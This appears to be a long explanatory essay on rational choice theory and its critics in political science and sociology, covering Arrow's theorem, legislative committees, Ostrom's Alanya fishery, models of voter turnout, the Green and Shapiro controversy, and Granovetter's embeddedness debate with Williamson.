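A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 Arrow proved that no rule of a very broad kind can do the job. Take at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Each voter ranks all the options, with ties allowed. The rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a single group ranking that is complete and also transitive, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. In its now standard form, the theorem says that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

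- If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Majority voting meets all three conditions, but as the school example shows, it doesn't always produce a transitive ranking. The Borda count, a points system, always does, but it breaks the second condition. Suppose a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1. Three voters rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the last two voters change their ranking to B, A, C, then A wins by 8 to 7, even though no one has changed their mind about A and B.

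The theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, so those who take it to mean that democracy is incoherent go too far. Black had already shown that majority voting works well when preferences are single-peaked. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. A system in which voters score each option can avoid this result, but it requires assuming that one voter's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's, and voters have a reason to exaggerate.

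### Why legislatures settle down

Cycles matter because many political choices don't fall on a single line. When three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, any two can outvote the third and take his share, so no division is stable. In the mid-1970s Richard McKelvey, a former student of Riker's, proved that with two or more issues, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless the voters' favourite points happen to line up in a special way.

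Requiring more than a bare majority helps make voting outcomes stable. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no alternative can win 64 percent of the vote against the average voter's favourite. But Congress passes most laws by simple majority and still doesn't constantly rewrite the budget. Tullock himself asked why real legislatures were so stable.

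Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist who had entered Riker's programme with a mathematics degree, found an answer in how legislatures organize their work. Shepsle (1979) added three features of real legislatures to the voting model: they divide their work among committees, give each committee its own subjects, and limit the amendments members may propose to a committee's bill.

Suppose three legislators have to set spending on schools and roads, in millions of dollars. The first wants 20 for schools and 60 for roads, the second wants 40 and 20, and the third wants 80 and 40. Each judges a budget by its distance from the one they want. If they vote on whole budgets, they can go round in a circle:

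| Current budget (schools, roads) | Proposal that beats it | Legislators in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 45, 35 | Second and third |
| 45, 35 | 50, 45 | First and third |
| 50, 45 | 40, 40 | First and second |

Now suppose that schools and roads belong to different committees, and that nobody may amend a school bill to change the road budget. Each vote then concerns only one budget, so Black's theorem applies. The median is 40 for schools and 40 for roads, so the legislature settles there. A majority would still prefer 45 and 35, but no one may propose it. Shepsle called this type of result a structure-induced equilibrium.

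The majority may not like the stable outcome. Suppose the third legislator, who wants 80 for schools, controls the schools committee, and current spending is 60. Any school bill that reached the floor would end up at 40, so she sends none and spending stays at 60. Lazear describes similar models in which Congress offers the president a bill that he would not have chosen but prefers to no bill. Suppose he wants to spend 40, Congress wants 100, and a veto would leave spending at zero. He will accept anything below 80, and Congress can get almost that much if it can commit to making no second offer.

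This seems to be the clearest case in which formal theory and knowledge of the field improved each other. Scholars like Fenno already knew a great deal about committees, but the cycling results gave them a new reason to think committees mattered. The theorists needed committees to explain why their prediction had failed. *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress* later used a revised version of the theory to reconsider Fenno's work on the House.

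Riker was not fully satisfied because, he argued, legislators also choose their rules. A majority that dislikes the results can change the procedure, and the cycle may start again in votes on the rules. The usual reply is that changing the rules takes time, and members can't easily foresee which future votes a new rule would make them lose.

### How many people should have to agree?

Buchanan and Tullock had already considered how people would choose rules in the first place, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone who has to pick a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes he will be on. He faces external costs, which come from decisions that others make against his interests, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

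External costs are highest if any single person can act for the group. Suppose any of 100 households can have its street repaired at the town's expense. A repair costs 1,000 dollars, or 10 dollars per household, and is worth 200 dollars to the household that orders it. The household orders the repair because it gains 190 dollars, even though the repair costs the town 800 dollars more than it is worth. Requiring more people to agree prevents more of these decisions, and if everyone must agree, nobody can impose a cost on anyone else.

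But unanimity gives every voter a veto, and so a reason to hold out for a larger share of the gains. If only 51 of 100 people have to agree, a coalition can replace a member who asks too much with one of the other 49. As the number required gets close to 100, it runs out of replacements. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group the costs of bargaining, including the good deals that fall through, might then "approach infinity".

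The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. With invented figures, in dollars per person, it might work like this for two kinds of decision:

| Votes needed out of 100 | Cost of deciding | Roads: external cost | Roads: total | Zoning: external cost | Zoning: total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 51 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 300 | 315 |
| 67 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 150 | 175 |
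| 90 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 40 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Buchanan and Tullock treated a 51 percent majority as one possible voting rule among many. In their analysis, a person choosing the rules would want a two-thirds majority for road repairs and near-unanimity for zoning, where a decision can destroy the value of his house. They noted that some towns did require most of the neighbours to agree before an owner could put land to a new use.

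The model's weak point is its assumption that people don't know which side they will be on. A family living next to a smoking factory knows it wants the law changed, and a rule of near-unanimity lets the factory's owner block the change. From the start, that family has a lot to lose if no agreement is reached. The model explains why people might accept different majorities for different decisions, but people who already know where they stand may still disagree about which majority to require.

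### Olson's large groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups of people with a common interest usually won't organize to pursue it, even if every member would gain. Many political scientists of the time assumed that they would.

Suppose the firms in an industry can lobby for a tariff that benefits all of them equally, whoever pays for the lobbying. The first 1,000 dollars of lobbying brings the industry 5,000 dollars, the second brings 2,500, the third 1,250 and the fourth 625. Together the firms should spend 3,000 dollars. If there are only three firms, each gets a third of the benefit. The first 1,000 dollars is then worth 1,667 dollars to a single firm, which will pay for it alone if it has to, but the second is worth only 833. So even a small group spends less on lobbying than it should. With 1,000 firms, the first 1,000 dollars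 of lobbying is worth only 5 dollars to each firm, so no firm pays for it.

Groups whose members benefit unequally do a little better. A firm with half the industry's sales, and so half the benefit, would pay for 2,000 dollars of lobbying, and its smaller rivals would benefit for free. Olson argued that large groups get organized mainly when they can force people to contribute or can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance. His argument helps explain why a handful of manufacturers often lobby more effectively than millions of consumers. But it also implies that large movements relying on unpaid volunteers would be rare, and that hardly anyone would vote in a national election.

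### Fishing by lottery in Alanya

Overfishing follows a similar logic, because a fisherman keeps everything he catches but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons, and many scholars concluded that only government control or private ownership could prevent it. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) point out in *The Drama of the Commons* that the argument depends on assumptions about what motivates people, what rules they follow and what the resource is like.

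Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, had reason to doubt those assumptions. For her dissertation in the 1960s, she had studied water producers near Los Angeles who organized to keep seawater out of their shared groundwater. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes how her colleagues later found nearly 1,000 case studies of shared resources, and eventually almost 5,000. Anthropologists, sociologists, historians, foresters and others had written them, mostly citing only people in their own discipline or region. Almost nobody had put together the published evidence that the tragedy of the commons was not universal.

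One of these cases came from *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem* (Berkes 1986), a study of Turkish coastal fisheries. In the late 1970s, about 100 fishermen worked from Alanya, on the Mediterranean coast, in 45 small boats. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, growing numbers of fishermen had crowded the best sites from 1960 on, setting their nets so close together that they blocked fish from reaching each other's nets. They worked out a solution over about 15 years.

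Every September the fishermen met in a coffee house. They listed everyone who wanted to take part and all the named fishing sites, which they spaced so that one net wouldn't block another. Then they drew lots for their starting places. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, when the migrating fish turned round, and then one site west every day. In 1983 there were 37 boats and only 34 sites, so three boats at a time had no site, and their crews mended nets or fished with lines while they waited. The fishermen gave a copy of the agreement to the mayor and the local police, but they mostly enforced it themselves, by social pressure and sometimes by threats of violence.

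A small example shows what the rotation achieved and why it needed enforcing. Suppose there are two boats and two sites, one yielding 100 kilograms of fish a day and the other 40. Two boats at the better site get 50 each, which is more than 40, so both go there and the other site stays empty. If they take turns, they catch 140 kilograms in total and average 70 each. But on his day at the poorer site, a fisherman could still gain 10 kilograms by breaking the agreement. If that site yielded 60, he would have no reason to cheat. Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-Level Natural Resource Management Institutions*, reached the same conclusion with a fuller model, in which a lottery doesn't enforce itself where sites differ greatly unless other features of the system support it. In Alanya, the man whose turn it was had good reason to go to his site, where he would find any intruder.

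An official in Ankara could hardly have designed this system, because it required knowing where the sites were, how far apart the nets had to be and when the fish turned round. The fishermen knew all this from their work. In a model that includes their rules, self-interested fishermen can do much better than in the simple version of the tragedy.

Alanya is better evidence about conflict than about conservation. The rotation assigned fishermen to fishing spots but didn't limit the total catch. The cooperative that ran the lottery had no legal power to keep newcomers out, and about half the fishermen didn't belong to it. Ostrom described two other Turkish fisheries that had not solved their problems.

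Ostrom used game theory throughout this work, and with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker she tested its predictions in the laboratory. Groups of eight people decided how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. A group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total, but the theory predicted that it would invest 64. Groups that couldn't communicate invested even more. In theory, talking should have made no difference, because nobody could enforce a promise, but groups that met face to face earned much more. Those that also agreed on their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible result, even after paying the fines.

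## Did rational choice models of politics survive empirical testing?

Rational choice theorists found voting harder to explain than almost anything else in politics. Voting takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so someone who votes only to change the result should usually stay at home. Downs had recognised this problem by 1957. His successors tried several solutions, and in the 1990s turnout became the critics' favourite example of what was wrong with the rational choice approach.

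### Why would anyone vote?

In the basic model, a citizen votes if

$$pB > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability that one vote decides the election, $B$ is what it is worth to the citizen to have the preferred candidate win, and $C$ is the cost of voting. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, give 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million as reasonable values of $p$ for an American presidential election. Suppose a win for the right candidate is worth 10,000 dollars to some voter. Even at 1 in 10 million, her vote is worth only a tenth of a cent to her.

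Turnout shouldn't fall to zero, because if nobody else voted, one vote would decide the election. But models that account for this and assume purely selfish voters still predict turnout below 1 percent in a large election. In recent decades, more than half of eligible Americans have usually voted in presidential elections.

In 1968 Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for the rewards of voting that don't depend on who wins, above all the satisfaction of doing one's duty:

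$$R = pB - C + D.$$

In Riker and Ordeshook's model, a citizen votes if $R$, the net reward from voting, is positive. They used surveys from the presidential elections of 1952, 1956 and 1960 to compare people who were alike in other respects. In 15 of 18 comparisons, those who expected a close race were more likely to vote, but a sense of duty made a larger difference.

If voting costs 10 dollars' worth of time, $D$ has to be worth at least 9.999 dollars, so the equation explains voting almost entirely by duty. Critics called it a tautology to say that people vote because they get something out of voting. In a 2006 commentary on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook replied that nobody makes this complaint about restaurants. He argued that people go to them because they are hungry, not to reduce world hunger, and that economists can say so without making the idea of rationality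 meaningless.

He had a point, and the surveys measured duty separately from voting. But hunger also explains when people eat, whereas a fixed sense of duty can't explain why turnout is higher in close elections and presidential ones. Ordeshook wrote that the original aim was to show that people respond to how close a race is. The equation doesn't explain that very well either. If a closer race makes a decisive vote ten times as likely, the vote's value rises from a tenth of a cent to one cent, which gives people little more reason to vote.

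Ferejohn and Fiorina (1974), in *The Paradox of Not Voting*, left out the probabilities and supposed that a voter wants to avoid regret. *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?* (Mayer and Good, 1975) defines regret as the gap between an act's payoff and the best payoff available to someone who had known the true state of affairs. Under the minimax regret rule, a person chooses the act whose worst possible regret is smallest. The table uses the same voter, a voting cost of 10 dollars and a coin toss to settle ties.

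| | Regret if her vote changes nothing | Regret if her vote would make or break a tie |
|---|---:|---:|
| She votes | $10 | $0 |
| She stays at home | $0 | $4,990 |

Suppose a citizen values her candidate's victory at 10,000 dollars ($B$) and voting costs her 10 dollars ($C$). If her vote would make or break a tie, it raises her candidate's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is worth 5,000 dollars. Her worst regret is therefore 4,990 dollars if she abstains, but only 10 dollars if she votes. She should vote under the minimax regret rule, which selects the option with the smallest worst regret. With two candidates, this holds whenever $B$ is more than four times $C$, so a victory worth 41 dollars would be enough.

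This rule predicts that people will vote, but it implies that turnout should be the same in a landslide as in a close race, because $p$ is no longer in the calculation. It also leads to terrible decisions elsewhere. Someone who only wanted to minimize her worst regret would never cross a road, even to reach the polling station, because a car might kill her. Critics also pointed out that, under this rule, anyone who would love to be president should write in their own name on the ballot.

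Edlin and colleagues kept the probabilities and gave up selfishness instead. Suppose a third of the population votes and each candidate expects between 47 and 53 percent. With $n$ voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is then about $1/(0.12n)$. If a voter thinks the better candidate is worth 10 dollars to each of the $N$ people in the country, and she values a dollar for a stranger at 10 cents, her vote is worth

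$$\frac{0.1 \times 10 \times N}{0.12\,n} = 25 \text{ dollars}$$

to her. A larger electorate makes her vote less likely to matter but increases the number of people it would help, and the two effects cancel out. Turnout also stabilizes itself, because each vote counts for more when fewer people vote.

This version makes testable predictions. Turnout should rise with the importance of the election and hardly vary with the size of the electorate, and people should vote for what they think is good for the country, even against their own interests. Edlin and colleagues found survey evidence on voters' motives broadly consistent with this. But their voter must be very sure of her judgment. Nearly half the country disagrees with her about which candidate is better, and if she took that as evidence, she might value her candidate's victory at much less than 10 dollars per person.

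Geys (2006) reviewed this literature in *Rational Theories of Voter Turnout* and concluded that the pure theory fails and that models improve as they move away from Downs's assumptions about behaviour. He thought the most promising models included social groups and learning.

### Green and Shapiro's charges

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, two political scientists at Yale, argued that the theory's trouble explaining turnout was typical. They examined research on turnout, collective action, legislatures and electoral competition in the United States, where rational choice had its best reputation. They found much theory but few tests, and thought that most of the predictions that passed those tests were banal. They blamed the ambition to find a universal theory of politics, which in their view led researchers to protect the theory from the evidence.

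Their first charge was that rational choice theorists explained behavior after the fact, and the duty term was an obvious example. Research on collective action supplied others. When people join large movements, contrary to Olson's argument, a theorist can look for some private reward they must have received. In *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything*, Shapiro later asked how likely it was that people choose between rallies for and against abortion clinics by comparing the refreshments.

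Green and Shapiro also complained that the predictions were too flexible to test. In Downs's model, the two parties converge on similar positions. In later models by the economist Donald Wittman and others, candidates who care about policy as well as winning, and aren't sure what voters want, take different positions. Whether real parties are similar or different, the result fits one of these models and can be counted as support for rational choice.

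Their example of selective evidence was Riker's search for voting cycles in American history. Even if he was right about every case, a list of cycles can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the votes without one.

They also thought many tests were too easy, because they compared the theory only with the hypothesis that the variable it emphasised had no effect. Riker and Ordeshook's finding about close races passes such a test, but parties also campaign harder when a race is close. The same pattern would appear if people voted because a canvasser knocked on their door, without calculating anything.

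Green and Shapiro's last charge was that theorists set arbitrary limits on where the theory applies. Some had responded to the turnout problem by saying that the theory shouldn't be applied to turnout. Fiorina, for instance, held that rational choice models are most useful where the stakes are high and few people are involved, since it isn't worth calculating carefully when your choice makes no difference. Green and Shapiro accepted that a theory can have limits, but objected when theorists set them only after a prediction had failed and gave no theoretical reason for them.

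### The defence

The journal *Critical Review* devoted a double issue to the debate in 1995, and Friedman (1996) collected the essays in a book, *The Rational Choice Controversy*. Fiorina replied that Green and Shapiro had misunderstood how scholars of American politics use the approach. He also thought they defined an empirical contribution so narrowly that hardly anyone in political science had made one. That may well be true, but rational choice theorists had invited a strict test by claiming to be more scientific than their colleagues. Cohn (1999), in *Irrational Exuberance*, reported that they considered themselves the only real scientists in the discipline and dismissed other approaches as history, literary criticism or journalism.

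Daniel Diermeier disputed the book's philosophy of science, which he found inconsistent with how the most successful sciences work. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, for example, astronomers didn't give up Newton's laws. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and so found Neptune. By this standard, it is acceptable to add a duty term to save a theory. But the duty term needs independent evidence, like the evidence astronomers got when they saw Neptune through a telescope.

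Johnson (1996), who taught at Rochester, made a similar argument about failed predictions in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*. He granted that theorists had tested their models too little. But the core idea of rationality is "thin", because it requires only that people have consistent preferences and pursue them efficiently. A modeller can predict almost nothing from it without adding particular goals, information and attitudes to risk. When a model fails, Johnson argued, the reasonable response is to change those details, which changes the predictions. This defence means that no single failure can count against the approach. Johnson accepted that, and said that researchers could judge the approach only against a rival, which Green and Shapiro hadn't supplied.

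His best argument was that critics who call the limits arbitrary need some idea of what proper limits would be, and that this requires a theory of when people behave rationally and when habit, culture or emotion takes over. Green and Shapiro had dismissed general theories of that kind and recommended modest generalizations, which they called common sense.

Johnson used Green's own research to show where this led. Green and Jonathan Cowden had studied white Americans' opposition to busing, the court-ordered transport of children to desegregate schools. They found that self-interest had little to do with people's opinions about busing but a lot to do with who joined protests. Green inferred that people think differently when they form opinions and when they decide how to act. Johnson suggested that people might be rational in both cases, since giving a pollster an opinion takes almost no effort,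 while protesting takes much more time and work. The explanation is neat, but Johnson offered it only as a sketch and already knew the result it had to fit.

In *Unification, Universalism, and Rational Choice Theory*, Ferejohn and Satz defended the ambition to explain many kinds of behaviour by one mechanism, which Green and Shapiro blamed for the other faults they found in rational choice research. They argued that such explanations are valuable in themselves, and that the aim is realistic because people everywhere act on intentions. But they conceded that the mechanism might work in the same way only within certain classes of choices. This is quite a large concession, because researchers still have to find out which classes those are.

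Susanne Lohmann showed that the critics Green and Shapiro had mistakenly treated many problems of collective action as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. Voting isn't like that, since a person who cares enough about the result should vote if nobody else will. She concluded that formal models are useful for catching such errors even if nobody tests them. She was right about the logic, but correcting it only raises predicted turnout from zero to less than 1 percent.

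In their rejoinder, Green and Shapiro repeated that three decades of rational choice had added little to what people knew about politics. But they also took up some of their critics' suggestions and proposed research on when the models work. They expected the models to work best where the stakes are high, the options are clear and people can learn from experience. Fiorina had made a similar point about high stakes and small numbers. The remaining difference was that Green and Shapiro wanted to find the models' limits by testing.

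Congress fits those conditions better than the electorate does, and even *Pathologies* admitted that some rational choice research on Congress was informative. One example is Keith Krehbiel's work on committees. A common theory held that members join the committees that matter most to their districts, so that farm-state members run agriculture and committees want more spending than the House as a whole. Krehbiel compared interest groups' ratings of committee members with their ratings of the whole House, and found that most committees weren't unusual. He proposed instead that the House uses committees to gather expertise, and keeps them representative so that it can trust what they report. Other scholars disputed his measures, but a rational choice theorist had tested a model's prediction, found that it mostly failed, and offered another model that could also be tested.

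### The Perestroika protest

Green and Shapiro's book didn't stop the spread of rational choice. Cohn cited a count in which rational choice accounted for about 40 percent of the articles in the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's leading journal. He also found professors who called rational choice practitioners "imperialists" and "colonizers".

In October 2000 an anonymous email, *On Globalization of the APSA and APSR* (Mr. Perestroika, 2000), began to circulate among American political scientists. Mr. Perestroika asked why the American Political Science Association and its journal had fallen into the hands of "poor game-theorists" who couldn't compete with economics students. Mr. Perestroika also asked why the discipline's predictive models had missed the collapse of the Soviet Union, why nearly all the association's presidents were white men, and why the journal had no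 room for history or for experts on particular regions. "We are in the business of Political Science and not failed Economics," the email read. About two weeks later, 125 scholars signed *An Open Letter to the APSA Leadership and Members*, which Rogers Smith of Yale had drafted.

Green and Shapiro had criticized rational choice theorists for testing their models too little, whereas the email attacked statistics along with game theory. It was also about power over jobs, prizes and space in journals. Bennett (2002), in *"Perestroika" Lost*, objected that the protesters made sweeping claims in apocalyptic language and put off people who favoured some of the same changes.

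The protesters got some of what they wanted. Theda Skocpol and Susanne Rudolph, whom the email had named as more representative leaders, each became president of the association within four years. In 2003 the association launched *Perspectives on Politics*, a journal with more room for broad essays and qualitative work. These changes weakened the idea that rational choice models were the only scientific way to study politics, though they are not evidence of whether the models were any good.

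### Joining models to data

Some rational choice theorists agreed that they had tested their models too little. In July 2001 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research, held a workshop on the split between political scientists who built mathematical models and those who analyzed data. The foundation's report, *The Empirical Implications of Theoretical Models*, includes an informal count of articles in the *American Political Science Review*. Two issues from 1981 contained one formal article and 17 empirical ones, and two from 1998 contained four and 12. Not one article in either year combined the two. (Cohn's figure of 40 percent presumably used a broader definition of rational choice.)

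The report attributed the split partly to training. Economics students usually had to take a year of mathematics and pass an examination on it before going further. Political science students had four or five years of funding, and those who studied other countries also had to learn languages and do fieldwork, so they took courses in modelling or in statistics but seldom in both. The workshop proposed that up to 1 million dollars be spent in 2002 on summer schools, conferences and research groups, and that every project include both a formal model and an empirical test.

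Combining rational choice models with statistical tests matters most when people react to one another. A stronger army makes a government readier to fight, but it also makes its rival readier to back down. War may therefore be most likely when the army is moderately strong, and rare when it is very weak or very strong. A standard regression that looks for a steady rise or fall could find no effect. Curtis Signorino of Rochester showed in 1999 that ordinary statistical methods can go wrong in this way, and he built the strategic choices into the statistical model.

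The foundation's funding for the programme was due to end in the summer of 2010, according to *A Workshop on the Integration of Emerging Formal and Empirical Methods* (2010). The summer schools continued after the funding ended, but their organizers still write in *About EITM* that "many gaps persist" between theory and empirical research.

### The turn to experiments

Hindmoor (2010), in *'Major Combat Operations Have Ended'?*, described attitudes to rational choice as a basic dividing line in the political science of the 1990s. He found more common ground by 2010, partly because practitioners had changed how they used and defended the approach, and partly because the social sciences around them had changed.

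One of those changes was the credibility revolution, which had begun in economics. Its supporters wanted researchers to base causal claims on something that assigns people to conditions more or less at random, such as an experiment or a legal cutoff. Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, used a language model to classify 91,632 articles published between 2003 and 2023. Among quantitative studies that tried to explain something, the share that used this kind of assignment rose from 15 to 40 percent. The share that relied mainly on the assumptions of a statistical model, such as an ordinary regression with control variables, fell from 57 to 39 percent.

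The change is smaller outside survey experiments, which typically show people different pieces of text and then ask for their opinions. These experiments made up 44 percent of the newer designs in 2023, and without them the share with such a design was only 27 percent. The figures are approximate, because the language model's classification of a study's design matched that of human coders 73 percent of the time. Torreblanca and colleagues also warn that they measured how political scientists justify their claims, not whether the claims are correct. Pepinsky (2025), in *Measuring the Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, thinks this kind of count understates the movement's influence, since researchers also learned from it to avoid causal language when they can't support it.

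Green helped to lead this change. He and Alan Gerber ran some of the discipline's early field experiments on turnout, and a later one is directly relevant to the duty term. Before a Michigan primary election in 2006, Gerber, Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to tens of thousands of randomly chosen households. Turnout was 29.7 percent among people who received nothing and 31.5 percent among those whose letter reminded them of their civic duty. It was 37.8 percent among those whose letter listed which members of the household and which neighbours had voted in earlier elections, and promised an updated list after the primary.

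So researchers can change and measure at least part of what Riker and Ordeshook had put into $D$. Much of it seems to be concern about what the neighbours will think, which a rational choice theorist can easily treat as a cost of staying at home. But the researchers didn't need a rational choice model to run the experiment, and they didn't get the size of the effect from one.

An experiment like this can't show much about what would happen if every campaign sent such letters, because people might get used to them and rival campaigns would respond. Political scientists still need formal models to study how people react to each other, and they continue to publish them in leading journals. The article that won a 2025 prize listed in the APSA's *Organized Section Awards* models how markets respond to a policy change and how officials enforce it. Those who want more variety in the discipline now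 criticize the search for causal effects instead. *Theory before method* (2026) argues that qualitative and observational research is losing ground to it.

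## How did sociologists respond?

From the 1920s to the 1960s, economists and sociologists largely ignored each other, according to Swedberg's *Economics and Sociology* (1990). Becker's work on discrimination, crime and the family ended this. The sociologist Mark Granovetter replied that economists misunderstood even markets, because they overlooked the personal relations through which people do business. James Coleman, a sociologist at Chicago and a friend of Becker's, instead tried to rebuild sociology on rational choice.

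### Granovetter on trust

In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, Granovetter (1985) argued that economists had an "undersocialized" view of people. In their model of a perfectly competitive market, buyers and sellers pursue their own interests and don't need to know whom they are dealing with. Many sociologists had the opposite, "oversocialized" view, in which people absorb the norms of their group so thoroughly that they follow them automatically. The economist James Duesenberry, commenting on Becker's first paper on fertility, had joked that economics is about how people choose and sociology about how they have no choices to make.

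Granovetter thought both views wrongly ignored people's current relationships. If people learn all their rules in childhood, their present friends and colleagues affect their behavior as little as they would affect an economist's isolated chooser. He similarly criticized models like Becker's for treating husbands and wives, or criminals and police, as typical members of a category with no shared past. In his own account, which he called embeddedness, people act purposefully, but their continuing personal relations affect what they can do and whom they trust.

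Granovetter tried out the idea on a question that economists had recently taken up: why don't people in business cheat more often? Some economists credited clever rules. Lazear, for example, had explained mandatory retirement as part of a pay scheme that discourages shirking. Young workers earn less than they produce and older ones earn more, so workers fired for shirking miss out on the high pay, but the firm needs a date when that high pay ends. Granovetter objected that people who were honest only because of such arrangements would keep looking for ways around them. Arrow had suggested that societies develop a general morality. Granovetter agreed that this morality exists to some extent, since otherwise nobody would hand a gas station attendant a 20-dollar bill for 5 dollars' worth of gas. But he doubted that it would hold up where being honest meant giving up a lot.

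Granovetter's own answer was that people prefer to deal with someone they or a trusted friend have dealt with before. They know a lot about that person, who also wants their future business and may have become a friend. He compared a burning theatre with a burning house. Everyone in the theatre would be safer walking out calmly, but each person has reason to run if the others might. Family members in the house trust each other, so they don't trample each other as they leave.

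Personal relations also make larger frauds possible. An embezzler needs someone to trust him with the accounts, and firms that rig bids need partners who can keep a secret. Diamond merchants seal deals with a handshake, but the owner of one diamond company invented sales with the help of his accounting staff, and in 1982 he arranged the murder of an employee who had talked to investigators. Granovetter therefore claimed that the amount of honesty and fraud depends on who is connected to whom, not that networks make people honest.

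### Williamson's theory of the firm

Granovetter then turned to the economist Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize with Elinor Ostrom. In *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), Williamson took up a question that Coase had raised in 1937: if markets work so well, why do people do so much of their work inside firms, where they follow orders? Williamson answered that firms take over a transaction when doing so reduces transaction costs.

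Suppose a car maker wants a supplier to make door panels. The supplier has to spend 1 million dollars on moulds that fit only this car, and the agreed price would leave it 1.2 million after running costs. Once it has bought the moulds, they are worth only 100,000 dollars as scrap. The car maker can now claim that sales are poor and offer a price that leaves the supplier 300,000. The supplier will accept, because scrapping the moulds would be worse, but it has lost 700,000 dollars on the deal. A supplier who foresees this won't buy the moulds. (The car maker is vulnerable too, if it can't quickly find panels elsewhere.)

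A contract could prevent the problem if it covered everything that might happen. But people can't foresee everything, which Williamson called bounded rationality, and some will exploit any gap, which he called opportunism. If the car maker owns the panel factory, a manager can settle the dispute with an order. Williamson therefore expected firms to buy standard goods on the market and to bring a transaction inside the firm when it is frequent and uncertain and requires investments that are worth little elsewhere. *New Economic Sociology and New Institutional Economics* (Richter, 2001) explains that Williamson later added arrangements between market and firm, such as long-term contracts with safeguards for both sides.

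Granovetter thought Williamson exaggerated both the disorder between firms and the order within them. One of his examples was Macaulay's Wisconsin businessmen, who settled disputes without looking at their contracts. Another came from the sociologist Robert Eccles, who studied house builders in Massachusetts. The builders could choose from many subcontractors but rarely used more than two or three in any trade, however many projects they had. Subcontractors on a fixed price have a reason to cut corners, but builders didn't need to take them over, because both sides expected to keep working together.

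Granovetter cited Melville Dalton's study of a chemical plant as evidence of disorder inside firms. Head office was supposed to count the plant's spare parts without warning, but someone usually tipped off the managers, who hid parts in dirty basements or moved them to departments the auditors had already inspected. Dalton thought the managers cooperated better at this than at their official work. Eccles interviewed nearly 150 managers in 13 companies about the prices that divisions of the same company charged each other, and many thought internal deals were harder than deals with outsiders.

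Granovetter therefore made a different prediction from Williamson's. He expected firms to feel pressure to merge with their suppliers where the two sides have no personal ties, or bad ones, and little pressure where they have stable, good ones. He didn't predict that this pressure would always lead to a merger, because he saw no reason to assume that firms always end up with the most efficient arrangement.

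### How economists replied

Williamson asked what "deeper insights" the talk of networks added, and whether economic reasoning really could not explain the effects. He thought trust was irrelevant to commerce, and that people who expect to depend on each other protect themselves with commitments that would be costly to break. When another sociologist, Charles Perrow, argued that firms expand to gain power, Williamson and a co-author replied that firms seeking power would buy up everything, whereas real firms are selective about what they buy.

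The sociologists Victor Nee and Paul Ingram pointed out that Granovetter's argument can't be used to predict whether a personal tie will produce trust, which seems to me a more damaging criticism.

They cited the old advice never to lend money to a friend. They thought personal ties need formal rules and enforcement behind them in modern economies, where cheating can be very profitable.

Richter complains that the sociologists mostly attacked Williamson's 1975 book and overlooked his later work. He cites a survey of about a hundred empirical studies that supported Williamson's theory. That is far more systematic evidence than Granovetter had, and Granovetter admitted that Dalton's plant might be exceptional. But a finding that firms bring risky transactions in-house doesn't show that personal ties are irrelevant. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare firms that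 face the same risk but have different ties to their suppliers.

### Dressmakers in New York

In *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, Uzzi (1996) tested Granovetter's idea in New York's dress trade, where economists would least expect it to work. Manufacturers there sent sewing and other work to hundreds of small contractors. Starting a business was cheap and replacing a contractor was easy, so friendship should have made little difference.

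Uzzi first spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms. The interviewees distinguished "market" relationships, in which, as one put it, "One hand doesn't wash the other", from "close" ones. Close partners trusted each other, shared detailed information and solved problems together. One manufacturer who was moving all his production to Asia told his close contractors nine months ahead, but not the others. This was risky, because contractors who know a customer is leaving have less reason to do good work for him. One of the close contractors told Uzzi that he had kept up his quality in return for the warning. Becker could have said that the two men cared about each other, but he would still have needed their shared history to explain why they did.

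Uzzi then used records from the garment workers' union, which covered more than 80 percent of the city's firms in this part of the trade. He measured how closely a contractor was tied to its customers by adding up the squares of the shares of its work that went to each of them:

$$\sum_j P_{ij}^2,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of contractor $i$'s output that goes to manufacturer $j$. A contractor that sends 40, 50 and 10 percent of its work to three manufacturers scores 0.42. One that works for a single manufacturer scores 1, and one that divides its work equally among ten scores 0.1.

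In 1991, 125 of 484 contractors went out of business. Uzzi estimated the risk of failure for the 479 with enough data, allowing for age, size, location and other differences. An otherwise average contractor had a 27 percent chance of failing if it spread its work across many customers, compared with 14 percent if it concentrated on a few. Contractors whose owners belonged to a group of firms linked by family, friendship or shared ownership also failed less often.

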